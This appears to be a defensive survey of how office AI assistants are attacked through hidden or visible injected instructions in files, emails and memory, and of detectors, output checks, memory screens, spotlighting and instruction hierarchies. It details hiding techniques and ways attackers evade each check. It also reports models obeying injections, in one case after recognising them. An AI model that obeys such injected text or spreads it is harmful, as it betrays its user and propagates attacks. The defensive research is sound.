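Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted text as concealed if its contrast ratio was below 4.5, the accessibility minimum for ordinary text. That limit suited their survey because they applied it only to passages they had already identified as injections. A platform scanning every office file would need a lower limit, because a medium grey often used for captions has a ratio of 4.48 on white, and most people can read it easily.

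*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower colour rule in its detector for résumés. The detector treats the red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255, as coordinates and flags text whose colour is less than 15 units from its background. A pale grey just outside this limit has a contrast ratio of about 1.08 on white, so text can pass the rule and still be practically invisible. The detector therefore also flags type below about four points, and it draws each piece of text and flags it if the brightness of the pixels hardly varies or if less than 1.5% of them differ from the background.

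Text colour alone doesn't show whether text is hidden, because white type on a dark heading is legible. *Hidden instructions in the document* recommends that Word users select everything and set the font colour to Automatic, but this manual check has the same problem because Word picks white wherever the background is dark. The check also misses text with the Hidden attribute, which stays invisible until the user turns on a separate display option.

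Position rules compare the text's coordinates with the edges of the page. To find covered text, Khodayari and colleagues used the browser to check which element was on top where the text should be.

The simplest detection method is to check for particular characters. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) flags every Unicode format character and any word that mixes Latin letters with another alphabet. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, automatically checks every encoded character in its code repository (*Detecting malicious Unicode*, daniel.haxx.se). Program code seldom needs invisible characters, but office documents need them more often because correct Persian spelling uses one and many emoji use another to join several symbols.

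Formatting rules are fast, but each one covers only a known way of hiding text. For example, text hidden with an altered font can pass every rule about colour, size and position.

### Rendering the page and comparing

The second method draws the page as a person would see it, reads the picture with optical character recognition (OCR), and looks for words extracted from the file that are missing from the picture, without checking how the text was hidden. Murray's PhantomLint does this for PDFs and web pages in five steps.

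1. It divides the document into blocks of text and records where each block lies on the page.
2. It compares each block with a list of ten phrases typical of injections, using a small model that scores similarity of meaning. Blocks that resemble none of them go no further.
3. It renders the page and cuts out the smallest area that contains the suspicious block.
4. It runs OCR on that area.
5. It lists the extracted words that OCR did not find. If they overlap with the suspicious phrase, it reports hidden text.

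If text extraction yields 40 words from a block and OCR finds only 25, the other 15 are hidden, whether they are white, tiny, off the page or behind a photograph. The method also works on altered fonts, because OCR reads the visible shapes rather than the character codes. Murray made 26 test documents covering nine ways of hiding text, and PhantomLint found the planted text in all 26 documents.

OCR only approximates what a person can see. It could read nearly white letters on a white page that no person would notice, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR. OCR also failed to read some very small print and some letters outside the English alphabet, which made visible words look hidden.

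The second step saves time by limiting OCR to a few blocks, but it makes detection depend on the attacker's wording again. An attacker can avoid the comparison by writing text that resembles none of the ten phrases. A platform could skip this step and compare every block, but that would require more computing and cause more false alarms from OCR errors.

Murray suggests converting Word files to PDF first. The scanner should then compare the PDF's image with the text extracted from the original Word file. By default, Word leaves text with the Hidden attribute out of a printout, and a conversion that works the same way would drop it from the PDF. If the scanner extracted its text from that PDF, E and V would match and the file would look clean, even though an assistant reading the original might still receive the hidden words.

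The résumé researchers also built a render-and-compare detector, but instead of OCR they used a model that accepts both images and text. The model receives pictures of all the pages and the full extracted text, reports any differences and judges whether someone hid the text on purpose. It can recognise a harmless decorative element that would confuse a simple comparison. But it has to read the hidden instructions, so Måløy's objection to models that inspect hostile text applies to it. It also sometimes reported that visible text was hidden.

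### What the detectors caught

The published results come from very different collections of files, so the table shows what each team measured and not a ranking.

| Detector | Files tested | Hostile files caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 119 real documents with AI prompts; 3,257 conference papers | 113 of 113 | 3 among the papers (0.09%) |
| Résumé detector, rules first | 62,029 real résumés | Total unknown | About 110 (0.2%) |
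| Résumé detector, image against text | The same résumés | Total unknown | About 44 (0.07%) |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid | 2,919 generated PDFs | 971 of 973 | 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4.0%) |
| ResumeShield | 104 generated résumés | 94.4% | None on clean résumés |

PhantomLint's 113 out of 113 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found most of those documents by searching the web for phrases known from earlier injections, and the tool's own list contains similar phrases. The result shows that the comparison works on real files with familiar wording, but gives little idea of how the tool would do against someone like Måløy, who reworded his instructions after each fix.

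The two résumé detectors differ mainly in speed and price. The rule-based detector first checks formatting locally, which takes about a second. Roughly 2% of résumés break a rule, and a language model then checks only their suspicious excerpts for attempts at manipulation. This detector averages 1.35 seconds and $0.0001 per résumé, compared with 24.82 seconds and $0.0134 for the image comparison. For about 200,000 résumés, the rule-based detector would cost $20 and the image comparison $2,680. The image comparison also tended to time out on documents of more than 20 pages.

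In return, an estimated 92.7% of its alerts were right, compared with 86.1% for the rule-based detector. The two detectors flagged 517 résumés in common, and all 100 of these that the researchers checked by hand were real cases. A platform could therefore get very reliable alerts by acting only when both detectors agree, but it would miss about 29% of the real cases that the two found between them.

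No one knows how many résumés with hidden text both detectors missed. Zhang and colleagues also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. They say this suggests that misses are rare, but the sample is too small to be strong evidence. If 3% of the unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. At that rate, the detectors would have missed about 1,800 résumés, more than twice as many as they found.

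The same study tested three general detectors that process only the extracted text. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, caught 5% of the manipulated résumés, and PromptArmor caught 7%. DataSentinel caught 87%, but it flagged nearly all of the 10,000 résumés in the test. Most of the hidden text was job skills and other keywords, which look normal in a résumé once the formatting is gone. A self-copying injection has to contain instructions, so text-only detectors should do better on it. However, PromptGuard caught only 25% in the CrackedPDFs test, where the hidden text did contain instructions.

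Thienpreecha and Subramanian got their best result with a hybrid detector, a trained model that uses both the extracted words and the commands that draw them on the page, since neither was enough alone. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of hostile files caught, was 0.96 out of 1. A trained model given only the drawing commands scored 0.65, and a set of fixed rules scored 0.62.

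But the hybrid model did poorly on a hiding method it had not been trained on. When the researchers excluded from training the method that spells out a message through selected letters of the text, the model gave the hostile file the higher score in only 42% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. Generated test files can also make a detector look better than it is. A simple model that used only the words got a perfect score, partly by learning markers that the researchers' software left in the hostile files.

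Scanning each file once would make the slower methods practical. PhantomLint took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop, which is far too long for someone waiting for a draft. An office suite could instead run the comparison when a file arrives or changes and store the result for every later reader, starting with the most widely shared files.

### Harmless hidden text

A lot of hidden text is legitimate. Web designers put descriptions off the screen for blind visitors whose software reads the page aloud. Templates can contain hidden notes on how to fill them in. *Too salty to handle*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, mentions emails that carry separate layouts for phones and computers and display only the one that fits. Marketing emails often include an invisible tracking image as well.

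Scanning software often lays invisible text over the picture of a page so that people can search it. A rule that flags the invisible rendering mode would raise a false alarm on every one of these files. Comparing the invisible text with the rendered page avoids these false alarms unless the OCR makes mistakes, because the same words appear in the picture.

Some people hide instructions for purposes that many would accept. *On Seeding Watermarks* describes invisible characters in a teacher's assignment that reveal which students pasted it into a chatbot. Murray found a preprint with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to use a particular phrase, so that the paper's authors could spot reviewers who had handed their work to an AI. An office assistant should ignore these instructions, as it should an attacker's, because its user did not ask for them, but it would be wrong to label them an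 attack in an alert.

Cisco Talos found hidden text far more often in spam and other malicious emails than in legitimate ones. Most of it is padding to confuse spam filters and contains no instructions. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million phishing emails with such padding since April 2026 in a single retail-themed campaign.

### How often hostile text occurs

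The résumé study checked the largest number of real documents. Its rule-based detector flagged 2,030 of 196,682 résumés, or about 1%. Subtracting the estimated false alarms leaves around 1,750, or 0.9%, not counting any the detector missed. In the part of the collection that goes back to 2019, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

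In more than 90% of the cases, the hidden text contained no instructions. Applicants had used it to list skills or made-up experience, a trick that predates language models and was originally meant for keyword searches. So around 0.1% of résumés contained instructions for an AI.

Injections are much rarer on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000, all on just 285 hosts. The search would have missed unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English, so the true number is higher. In their wider collection, which added results from two other search services, about 87% of the injections were invisible to visitors. Many were in parts of a page that browsers never display. The rest were most often hidden by low contrast, a covering element or a position outside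 the visible window.

Neither figure applies directly to a company's shared drive. Most colleagues writing a quarterly report lack the obvious motive that job applicants have to manipulate a screening program. The rate for ordinary office files is probably well below that for résumés, though a drive that takes in many outside documents could be an exception.

### Why most alerts may be false

When hostile files are rare, even a good detector produces mainly false alarms. Let p be the share of files that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is then

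dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

In a hypothetical example, a detector catches 99% of hostile files and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1 file in 100 is hostile, then in a set of 10,000 files the detector flags 99 of the 100 hostile files and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A third of its 297 alerts are real.

If only 1 file in 10,000 is hostile, a million files include 100 hostile ones. The detector catches 99 of them but also flags 19,998 harmless files. Only about 0.5% of the alerts are real, so someone who investigated them all would check about 200 harmless files for each hostile one.

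The CrackedPDFs detector's measured false-alarm rate of 4.0% is above that 2%, and PhantomLint's 0.09% is below it. At 4.0%, about one alert in five would be real if 1 file in 100 were hostile. At 0.09%, about one alert in ten would be real if 1 file in 10,000 were hostile, assuming PhantomLint caught them all. Murray's own test illustrates the effect. He scanned the accepted papers of a large 2025 machine-learning conference because its organisers had reported hidden prompts in some of them. PhantomLint raised three alerts in 3,257 papers, and all three were false. It is unclear whether the hidden prompts had been removed before he downloaded the papers or the tool missed them.

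Part of the problem comes from asking a detector to identify hostile files. If it only had to detect text that the reader can't see, an alert about a template's hidden notes would be correct. Whether this easier task is enough depends on what the platform does with the result.

### What to do with hidden text

One response is to show the text to the user. Since 2025, the code-hosting service GitHub has displayed a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text (GitHub, 2025). It asks people to open the file in an editor that reveals the hidden characters and check that they are needed. This extends an earlier warning about characters that reverse the direction of text. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) said that people who used those characters deliberately could ignore the earlier warning.

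Showing the hidden text leaves the document unchanged and lets a person decide what to do. This works only if the person pays attention, which gets harder when most alerts are false, and if the warning appears where they will see it. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot found the file on OneDrive by itself, so a warning in the file viewer would have gone unseen. The assistant would have to show the warning alongside the draft.

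The platform can also remove hidden text from the file. Cisco Talos recommends stripping it from incoming emails before any other program reads them. This protects every later reader, including assistants from other companies. But it changes somebody else's document, and it can delete descriptions that blind readers depend on or evidence that an investigator needs. Barach's system also converts letters that resemble Latin ones into Latin letters, which would garble a document written in Russian. A platform that removes text should at least keep the original file and mark where it made cuts.

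Withholding is milder because it leaves the file unchanged and only keeps the hidden part out of the context window. GitHub does this for its coding agent, which doesn't receive HTML comments in bug reports because other readers would not see them. In its security principles for such agents, GitHub says it tries to remove all invisible or masked text first, so that the agent receives only what the code's maintainers can clearly see. If the detector raises a false alarm, the assistant misses only a little context, so withholding suits a detector that is often wrong about intent. However, the file still contains the hidden text, which can affect an assistant without this protection.

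The strictest form of withholding would give the model only the text that OCR extracts from the rendered page. This would remove nearly all hidden text, but a misread digit in a financial report could do as much damage as a small attack.

Finally, the platform can give the model the formatting that shows a passage was invisible. Copilot's conversion removed this information when it dropped the colour. Khodayari and colleagues tested how much formatting helps by asking 13 models to summarise web pages that contained real injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when given plain text, and 1.1% when given either the page's HTML or a structured snapshot of the page as the browser displays it.

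The HTML result is hard to interpret because the long code overloaded some models and 20% of those runs ended in errors. The snapshots caused errors in only 3.5% of runs, so they make a fairer comparison. But software that produces such snapshots usually omits some of what the browser does not display. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model not receiving the hidden text, rather than from its judgement.

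There is evidence against relying on that judgement. In six runs a model explicitly identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. Cisco Talos passed the complete code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model, and asked what the sender intended. A little hidden text changed the answer, even though the code showed that the text was invisible. Passing on the formatting is better than discarding it, but it leaves the decision to the model.

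For an office assistant, the best default seems to be to withhold hidden text, briefly tell the user that the file contained it, and offer a way to view it. Speaker notes, comments and image descriptions need an exception, because users often want the assistant to read them. The application can already identify these and display them on request. It has no separate place to display white-on-white text, but a user who wants the assistant to read that text can make it black. These measures don't prevent the assistant from writing hidden text itself, so its drafts also need a check.

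### Instructions in plain view

All these methods depend on a difference between E and V, and an attacker can remove that difference by leaving the text visible. In Barach's tests, every injection that got past the detector was visible. With all the filters running, 16.7% of the attacks still worked on the simple program that stood in for a screening model. Microsoft also notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection, and it describes guaranteed detection of injections in general as an unsolved research problem.

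Barach argues that visibility is a real disadvantage for the attacker, since a person may now read the instructions. This is true of a résumé, which a recruiter will probably open, but less true of a 60-page supplier contract that Copilot finds by searching a drive, particularly if the instructions look like a note on house style, as one did in the file-sharing simulation.

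## Checking what the assistant writes before it is saved

An injection that gets past the scan of incoming files and deceives the model can spread only if the assistant writes it into a new file. Checking the assistant's output before it is saved can therefore stop the spread even when every earlier defence has failed.

The platform can check the assistant's writing before it is saved because ordinary software, not the model, writes to the file. The model generates text and formatting, usually as a request to a writing tool. The software can carry out the request, correct it, refuse it or hold it until the user has reviewed it, and a model following injected instructions cannot override the software.

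An output check can also make up for mistakes in input filtering. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences wrongly interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts. Most of these texts contained legitimate instructions, as technical manuals do. Checking the model's response helped to recover from over-strict input filtering because it examined what the model had done.

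The check has to cover every way the assistant can write. In the file-sharing simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), checking only the assistant's first draft would have missed whatever the attacker's server added to that draft. Emails, chat messages and memory entries need checking for the same reason.

However, checks for copied instructions do not find other damage. None of the checks below would detect that Copilot had halved the figures in a report.

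### Refusing invisible formatting

TechRadar reports that in Måløy's demonstration, Copilot itself put the copied instructions in white type. Someone who asks for a quarterly report doesn't need invisible text, so the writing tool can block it regardless of the model's output. The rule would work in four steps.

1. The tool applies the proposed edit to a temporary copy of the document.
2. It measures the new or changed text: its contrast with the background, its size, its position, any Hidden attribute and any invisible characters.
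3. If the text fails a limit, the tool rejects the edit or replaces the formatting with the document's normal style.
4. It saves the file only when all the new text passes.

The temporary copy matters because two edits can together hide text that neither would hide alone. For example, an assistant could write a paragraph in black and later turn the background black. Limiting the check to new or changed text lets the assistant work on a template that already contains hidden notes.

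The measurements are the same as for incoming files, but the limits can be stricter because the platform controls what formatting its assistant may produce, while it has to accept whatever outsiders use. A minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 would be too strict for other people's files, but here it would only make the assistant's grey captions slightly darker. The checks still need exceptions for legitimate invisible characters, and the assistant can use separate functions to write speaker notes and image descriptions.

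Rejecting an edit that contains hidden text keeps that text out of the file, but the model may try again with visible text. Correcting the formatting makes the copied instructions visible in the report, so the user may notice and delete them, but until then the report can still pass them on to other assistants. A better response is to hold the whole draft and re-examine its sources, because an assistant that tries to write white text on a white page has probably read injected instructions.

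The rule fails when the attacker leaves the text visible, as in the file-sharing simulation. No one seems to have published measurements of how much such a rule would slow an outbreak. Its effect would depend partly on how often users delete a strange paragraph once they can see it.

### Comparing the draft with its sources

Instructions that copy themselves appear both in what the assistant reads and in what it writes. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024), the paper that introduced Morris II, presents a guardrail based on this, called the Virtual Donkey. It runs inside an email assistant after the model has drafted a message.

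1. The guardrail collects the draft and the emails that the model had in its context window.
2. It compares the draft with each email on three measures of overlap, each from 0 to 1. BLEU counts short runs of identical words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR matches single words and also accepts some variations, such as different endings.
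3. It keeps the highest value of each measure.
4. A small classifier turns the three values into a probability that the draft contains a self-copying prompt.
5. If the probability reaches a threshold, the guardrail alerts the user, who decides whether to send the message.

Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, gives the numbers inside DonkeyRail, a later public version of the guardrail. With B for BLEU, L for ROUGE-L and M for METEOR, the probability is

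P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −7.57 + 8.43 B − 3.16 L + 18.38 M.

A draft with no overlap gets a probability of about 0.0005, and an exact copy of a source gets more than 0.9999. The calculation is quick and needs no second language model.

Cohen and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on 10,000 emails that a model had drafted for 100 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public. For half of the drafts, one of the ten source emails contained the Morris II prompt. With its threshold set to catch every attack in the test data, the classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless drafts.

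They then tested the trained guardrail on attacks and emails that were not in its training data. The first two columns of results below use the default threshold of 0.5, and the last column shows the false alarms when the threshold is set to catch every attack.

| Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms if every attack is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, Enron emails | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
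| New task: write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other ways of overriding the model's rules | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Original attack, Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The guardrail performed well on new attacks at the default threshold. It did worse on a different email archive, where it flagged about one harmless draft in eight, so a company would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own mail. In four of the five new tests, catching every attack would mean flagging too many harmless drafts, because a few attack drafts score no higher than ordinary ones.

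The guardrail can still slow the spread without catching every email. Even the lowest detection rate in the table, 93.6%, would bring any reproduction number below about 15 to less than 1 if every alert stopped the email, but an alert does not stop the email if the user dismisses it. Cohen and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the guardrail, and they describe it as a way to make attacks take more effort, not as reliable prevention.

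### Honest quotation and reworded instructions

Shared wording suggests that an instruction has spread but does not prove it, and Xiao tested how reliable this sign is. An email assistant read nine ordinary emails and one containing a harmless planted procedure, which told it to add seven to a ticket number, write the result on a separate line and pass the procedure on. A draft counted as a working carrier only if each of the next two assistants added seven to a new ticket number of its own, so that copying an old answer would not count.

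Xiao ran 72 versions of the planted email, including reworded, reformatted and encoded ones. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of the 72 drafts were working carriers. DonkeyRail caught 11 of them. It gave one of the 8 it missed a probability of only 0.013, yet both later assistants carried out the procedure. With GPT-6.1 Sol, none of the drafts were working carriers.

The overlap measures compare whole texts, so a short set of instructions inside a long email can have little effect on them. Searching for the longest identical passage would avoid that weakness but would still miss reworded instructions. In the file-sharing simulation, 68% of new files from affected assistants contained the copying instruction, but only 55% contained it word for word. A search for exact copies would have missed about a fifth of the copied instructions, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

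Xiao gave the assistants 192 legitimate office requests, split equally among acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and template reuse. DonkeyRail wrongly flagged 70 of Luna's replies and 98 of Sol's. It flagged no acknowledgements and few paraphrases, but it flagged every quotation and template that the assistants had reproduced in full as asked. Half of the requests called for copying, so these totals overstate the false-alarm rate for a typical inbox. They may be closer to the rate for an office assistant that drafts contracts from standard clauses.

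Raising the threshold did not help. Xiao set a higher threshold that produced no false alarms on a separate set of legitimate replies, but on the test replies it still flagged 15 from Luna and 69 from Sol, and it caught only 1 of the 19 working carriers.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted as an attack. Xiao found that several of the guardrail's public data files recorded a reply as a copy exactly when it contained one fixed phrase from the attack. A detector of shared wording was therefore tested on copies identified by their wording. Xiao gives a simple mathematical example of how misleading this can be. Suppose a detector ranks replies perfectly according to the phrase, and the phrase correctly indicates whether a reply really spreads in a share *a* of cases, regardless of the detector's score. If half the replies are recorded as copies, the chance that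 the detector ranks a reply that really spreads above one that doesn't is also *a*. If *a* were 0.6, a detector that looked perfect would rank such pairs correctly 60% of the time.

The result for Luna is still useful to a platform. Stopping 11 of 19 carriers would reduce a reproduction number of 2.1 to about 0.9, just below the threshold for growth. But 19 is a small sample. At the lower end of Xiao's uncertainty range, where the detector catches 35%, the reproduction number would be about 1.4 and the outbreak would continue.

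Comparing meaning instead of wording would catch more paraphrases, but it could also flag good summaries, which are close in meaning to their sources and are one of the main things people ask an assistant for. Ignoring quoted passages doesn't solve the problem either. In an earlier round of the experiment, Xiao removed quotations and marked-off blocks before scoring, and detections fell from 7 to 0 while all 128 false alarms remained.

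The missing information is whether the user wanted the copying. A company's rules can permit the copying in one conversation and forbid it in another with the same words, so a detector that examines only the words can't be right about both. Xiao made 64 such pairs. A detector without the rules necessarily got half the cases right, while checking the rules gave the correct answer in every case.

A platform already has some of this information. It has the user's request and a record of which source text was hidden. A model that reads only the request can judge whether the user wants a quotation, without being exposed to the hostile source. Users rarely ask to quote text they cannot see, so a passage copied from hidden text into a draft should trigger an alert even if it is short.

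### Planted memories

A carrier in an assistant's memory remains after the file that put it there is gone. In the file-sharing simulation, assistants often read a carrier in one session and wrote the next carrier in a later session, so the original was no longer among the sources. Copy detection would have to compare the draft with the loaded memories as well as the sources.

A bad memory entry can also corrupt the assistant's own checks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a run in which an assistant inspected the file that the attacker's server had returned and accepted it because the added text matched a preference in its memory. Affected assistants almost always kept the goal and the copying instruction for as long as 15 time steps.

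Microsoft's February 2026 post *Manipulating AI memory for profit* describes companies that plant memories in AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each button is a link whose web address contains a prompt asking the assistant to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found their examples by reviewing 60 days of AI-related links in email. Several promoted health or financial sites, and the most aggressive tried to store whole passages of marketing copy.

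Every prompt used an expression such as "remember" or "in future conversations". Microsoft therefore advises security teams to search email and chat for links to assistants that contain these words, though this will stop working if advertisers choose different words. Copilot users can view and delete their saved memories. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several of the reported behaviours.

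These links put their text where the user normally types, so a memory check that tests whether an instruction came from the user would wrongly accept it. The application can avoid this by recording that the prompt came from a link and asking the user to confirm before it stores anything.

Instructions in a document can also make an assistant store false memories. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, combined ordinary documents with instructions to store a false memory about the user. When the false memory concerned a preference or belief, Kimi-K2.6 stored it in 95% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. The researchers then tested three live web services with 25 attacks each, all of which had worked in the earlier tests. The attacks succeeded 24 times with ChatGPT, 24 with Claude and 22 with Kimi.

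Coding assistants may be harder to affect in this way. In preliminary work, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026, *Bad Memory*) found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own memory files. Instructions already in those files could still influence later sessions. The application's design seems to matter as much as the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when they ran it in set-ups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's.

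### Screening what goes into memory

A memory screen receives a proposed entry and decides whether to store it, reject it or ask the user. It has to sit at the point of storage, because an assistant can decide to save something for several reasons. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four:

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful;
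- a summary that the application makes when a conversation gets too long;
- a completed task that the assistant turns into a reusable procedure.

They found that agents typically run no check between deciding to save something and saving it. Screening only explicit requests to remember something would miss the other three routes. In their tests on two agent programs, false claims repeated across the sources ended up in the saved summary in 45% of cases with OpenClaw and 85% with Hermes.

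*Share-Borne AI Virus* directly tests screening with Jev, a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. The researchers gave Jev the full list of an assistant's memories and asked whether the list showed signs of prompt injection. Jev flagged all 104 lists affected by the main attack template, each with a probability of at least 0.98. It flagged none of 104 harmless lists, the highest of which scored 0.04.

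However, the harmless lists contained only facts and preferences. When the researchers added legitimate instructions, such as a user's request to always confirm the total before ordering, Jev flagged all 24 of the new lists. It was detecting instructions whether or not they were hostile. When the researchers instead asked whether the instructions appeared to come from someone other than the user, false alarms fell to 4 of 24, and Jev still flagged every list affected by the main template. The four remaining false alarms involved routines for handling data, such as archiving chat logs every week.

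With the original question, Jev also flagged all 12 affected lists after another model reworded the instructions in them. It flagged 11 of 12 different styles of attack with either question, though some scores with the original question were barely above the 0.5 threshold. These tests were small, and nobody had tuned the attacks to get past Jev.

False beliefs without instructions were much harder to detect, and Jev flagged only 1 of 5. Missing them is less serious for the spread, because the attack needs its copying instruction to reach more assistants, but the affected user's assistant still has a false belief.

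Dash and colleagues found a similar weakness in detectors that examine incoming text. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable instructions but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records, such as a network guide that describes entering a password on the attacker's website as normal procedure. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not improve it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the check should happen when an entry is stored, by comparing it with what the assistant is authorised to keep, but they did not test such a check.

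Restricting what the assistant saves may help even without a detector. Plausible false facts entered OpenClaw's memory in 8% of tests and Hermes's in 65%, and the researchers attribute much of the difference to Hermes's more permissive policy. A platform could go further and save only what the user has stated or confirmed. The assistant would then retain less from the documents it reads, though retaining such information is part of the reason for giving it a memory.

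### Whether a check can be fooled

Måløy's objection to models that inspect hostile text applies to Jev, because an attacker could look for wording that lowers its score. An attacker could also mislead Jev about who gave an instruction by writing an entry in the style of the user's own preferences, because Jev infers the origin from the wording.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a related defence, a warning that told the assistant not to form memories from outside content. They used an automated method to improve the warning. With Kimi-K2.6, it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% when they let their attack program adapt to the warning. These figures don't carry over to Jev, which is a separate classifier rather than an instruction to the assistant, but they are a good reason to expect Jev's perfect score to fall under a tailored attack.

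The wording of a text cannot change the result of a formatting rule, but the rule establishes only that the text is visible, and an attacker can satisfy it by using black type. Copy detection has a similar limitation. Injected instructions cannot change how it counts words, but they can pass if the assistant rewords them.

It is therefore more useful to compare what an attacker loses by avoiding each check. The user may notice visible instructions. Instructions that the assistant has to reword at every hop may lose a part they need to work, though the eight carriers that DonkeyRail missed show that such instructions can survive at least two further assistants. An attacker who plants only a false belief can often get past the memory screen, but gives up the instruction that makes the attack copy itself.

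The consequences of a wrong decision also differ. A platform can enforce the formatting rule automatically, because a mistaken refusal usually means the assistant has to choose another colour. Copy detection flags too many legitimate replies for automatic blocking. In Xiao's test, blocking every flagged reply would have cut the number of legitimate tasks that Sol completed from 188 to 93. It is better to hold a flagged draft for the user to review, and to show the shared passage and its source. The same applies to a flagged memory, which the assistant can leave out of later conversations until the user confirms it.

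## Telling the model which text comes from an untrusted source

A drafting model receives the user's request and its sources as one sequence of tokens, so a platform can help by labeling where each piece of text came from. It can mark the source text and tag messages from other agents, and it can also choose a model trained to rank instructions by source. The labels don't block any text, so they help only if the model takes them into account.

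### Marking the source text

In spotlighting, the application alters source text in a recognisable way before the model reads it. It also adds a note to its standing instructions that explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey any text that carries it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, introduced the method at Microsoft in three forms. Applied to a harmless sentence, they look like this:

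| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No marking | `Revenue rose in March` |
| Delimiters | `<<Revenue rose in March>>` |
| Datamarking | `Revenue^rose^in^March` |
| Encoding | `UmV2ZW51ZSByb3NlIGluIE1hcmNo` |

Delimiters mark only where the untrusted text begins and ends. Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so every passage is labeled, even deep in a long document. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard way to represent data with 64 characters. Capable models can read base64 directly.

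Hines and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 generated documents, each containing an injected instruction to abandon the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, between 50% and 60% of the attacks worked. Warning the model not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. These results date from early 2024 and cover one simple kind of attack that nobody had adapted to the markings.

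Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot, though the more capable GPT-4 handled encoded text adequately on most of the tests. All four tests involved short answers, so the scores are little evidence of how well a model would draft a financial report from encoded tables, where one misread digit matters.

An attacker who learns the delimiters can write a closing one into the document, and whatever follows will look like the platform's own text. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against using delimiters at all. Datamarking can also be evaded if it only replaces spaces, because an attack written without spaces would carry no markers. They recommend choosing a new random marker for every request and inserting it at random points. A marker of k characters drawn from a set of N has N^k possible values, so five characters from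 a set of 30 give about 24 million. Such a marker is very hard to forge, but an attacker can still look for text that the model will follow even when it is marked.

Hines and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear why spotlighting works. Google tried a version with Gemini, inserting a marker every eight characters in incoming emails. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of familiar attack phrases. If that is the main reason spotlighting works, the model may be failing to recognise the attack rather than treating the marked text as untrusted, and an attacker could search for phrases that still work when broken up.

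### Tagging messages between agents

When several agents work in a chain, the first might read an email and pass a summary to the next. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes the weakness of letting one agent's output become another's trusted input. Injected text from an outsider's email can reach the second agent looking like an ordinary request.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, proposed LLM Tagging, in which software labels each message with the name of the agent that wrote it before passing it on. They tested the tags against self-copying prompts in chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their own, the tags lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%.

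The tags worked much better when combined with other defences. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's instructions reduced the attack success rate to 3%, and adding datamarking reduced it to zero. Datamarking without tags also blocked every attack until Lee and Tiwari rewrote the attack to neutralise the marker, after which 76% of attempts succeeded. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that automatically generated ones can get past such defences, so those attacks may also get past the combination of tags and datamarking.

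An agent's name also shows only who passed the message on. If the company's own assistant summarises a hostile email, the summary carries the assistant's name, which doesn't show the next agent that the content came from the email.

### Training models to rank instructions

Marking depends on a note in the prompt, but a developer can also train a model to treat text differently depending on its source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the application developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by the user's, with web pages and other tool results last.

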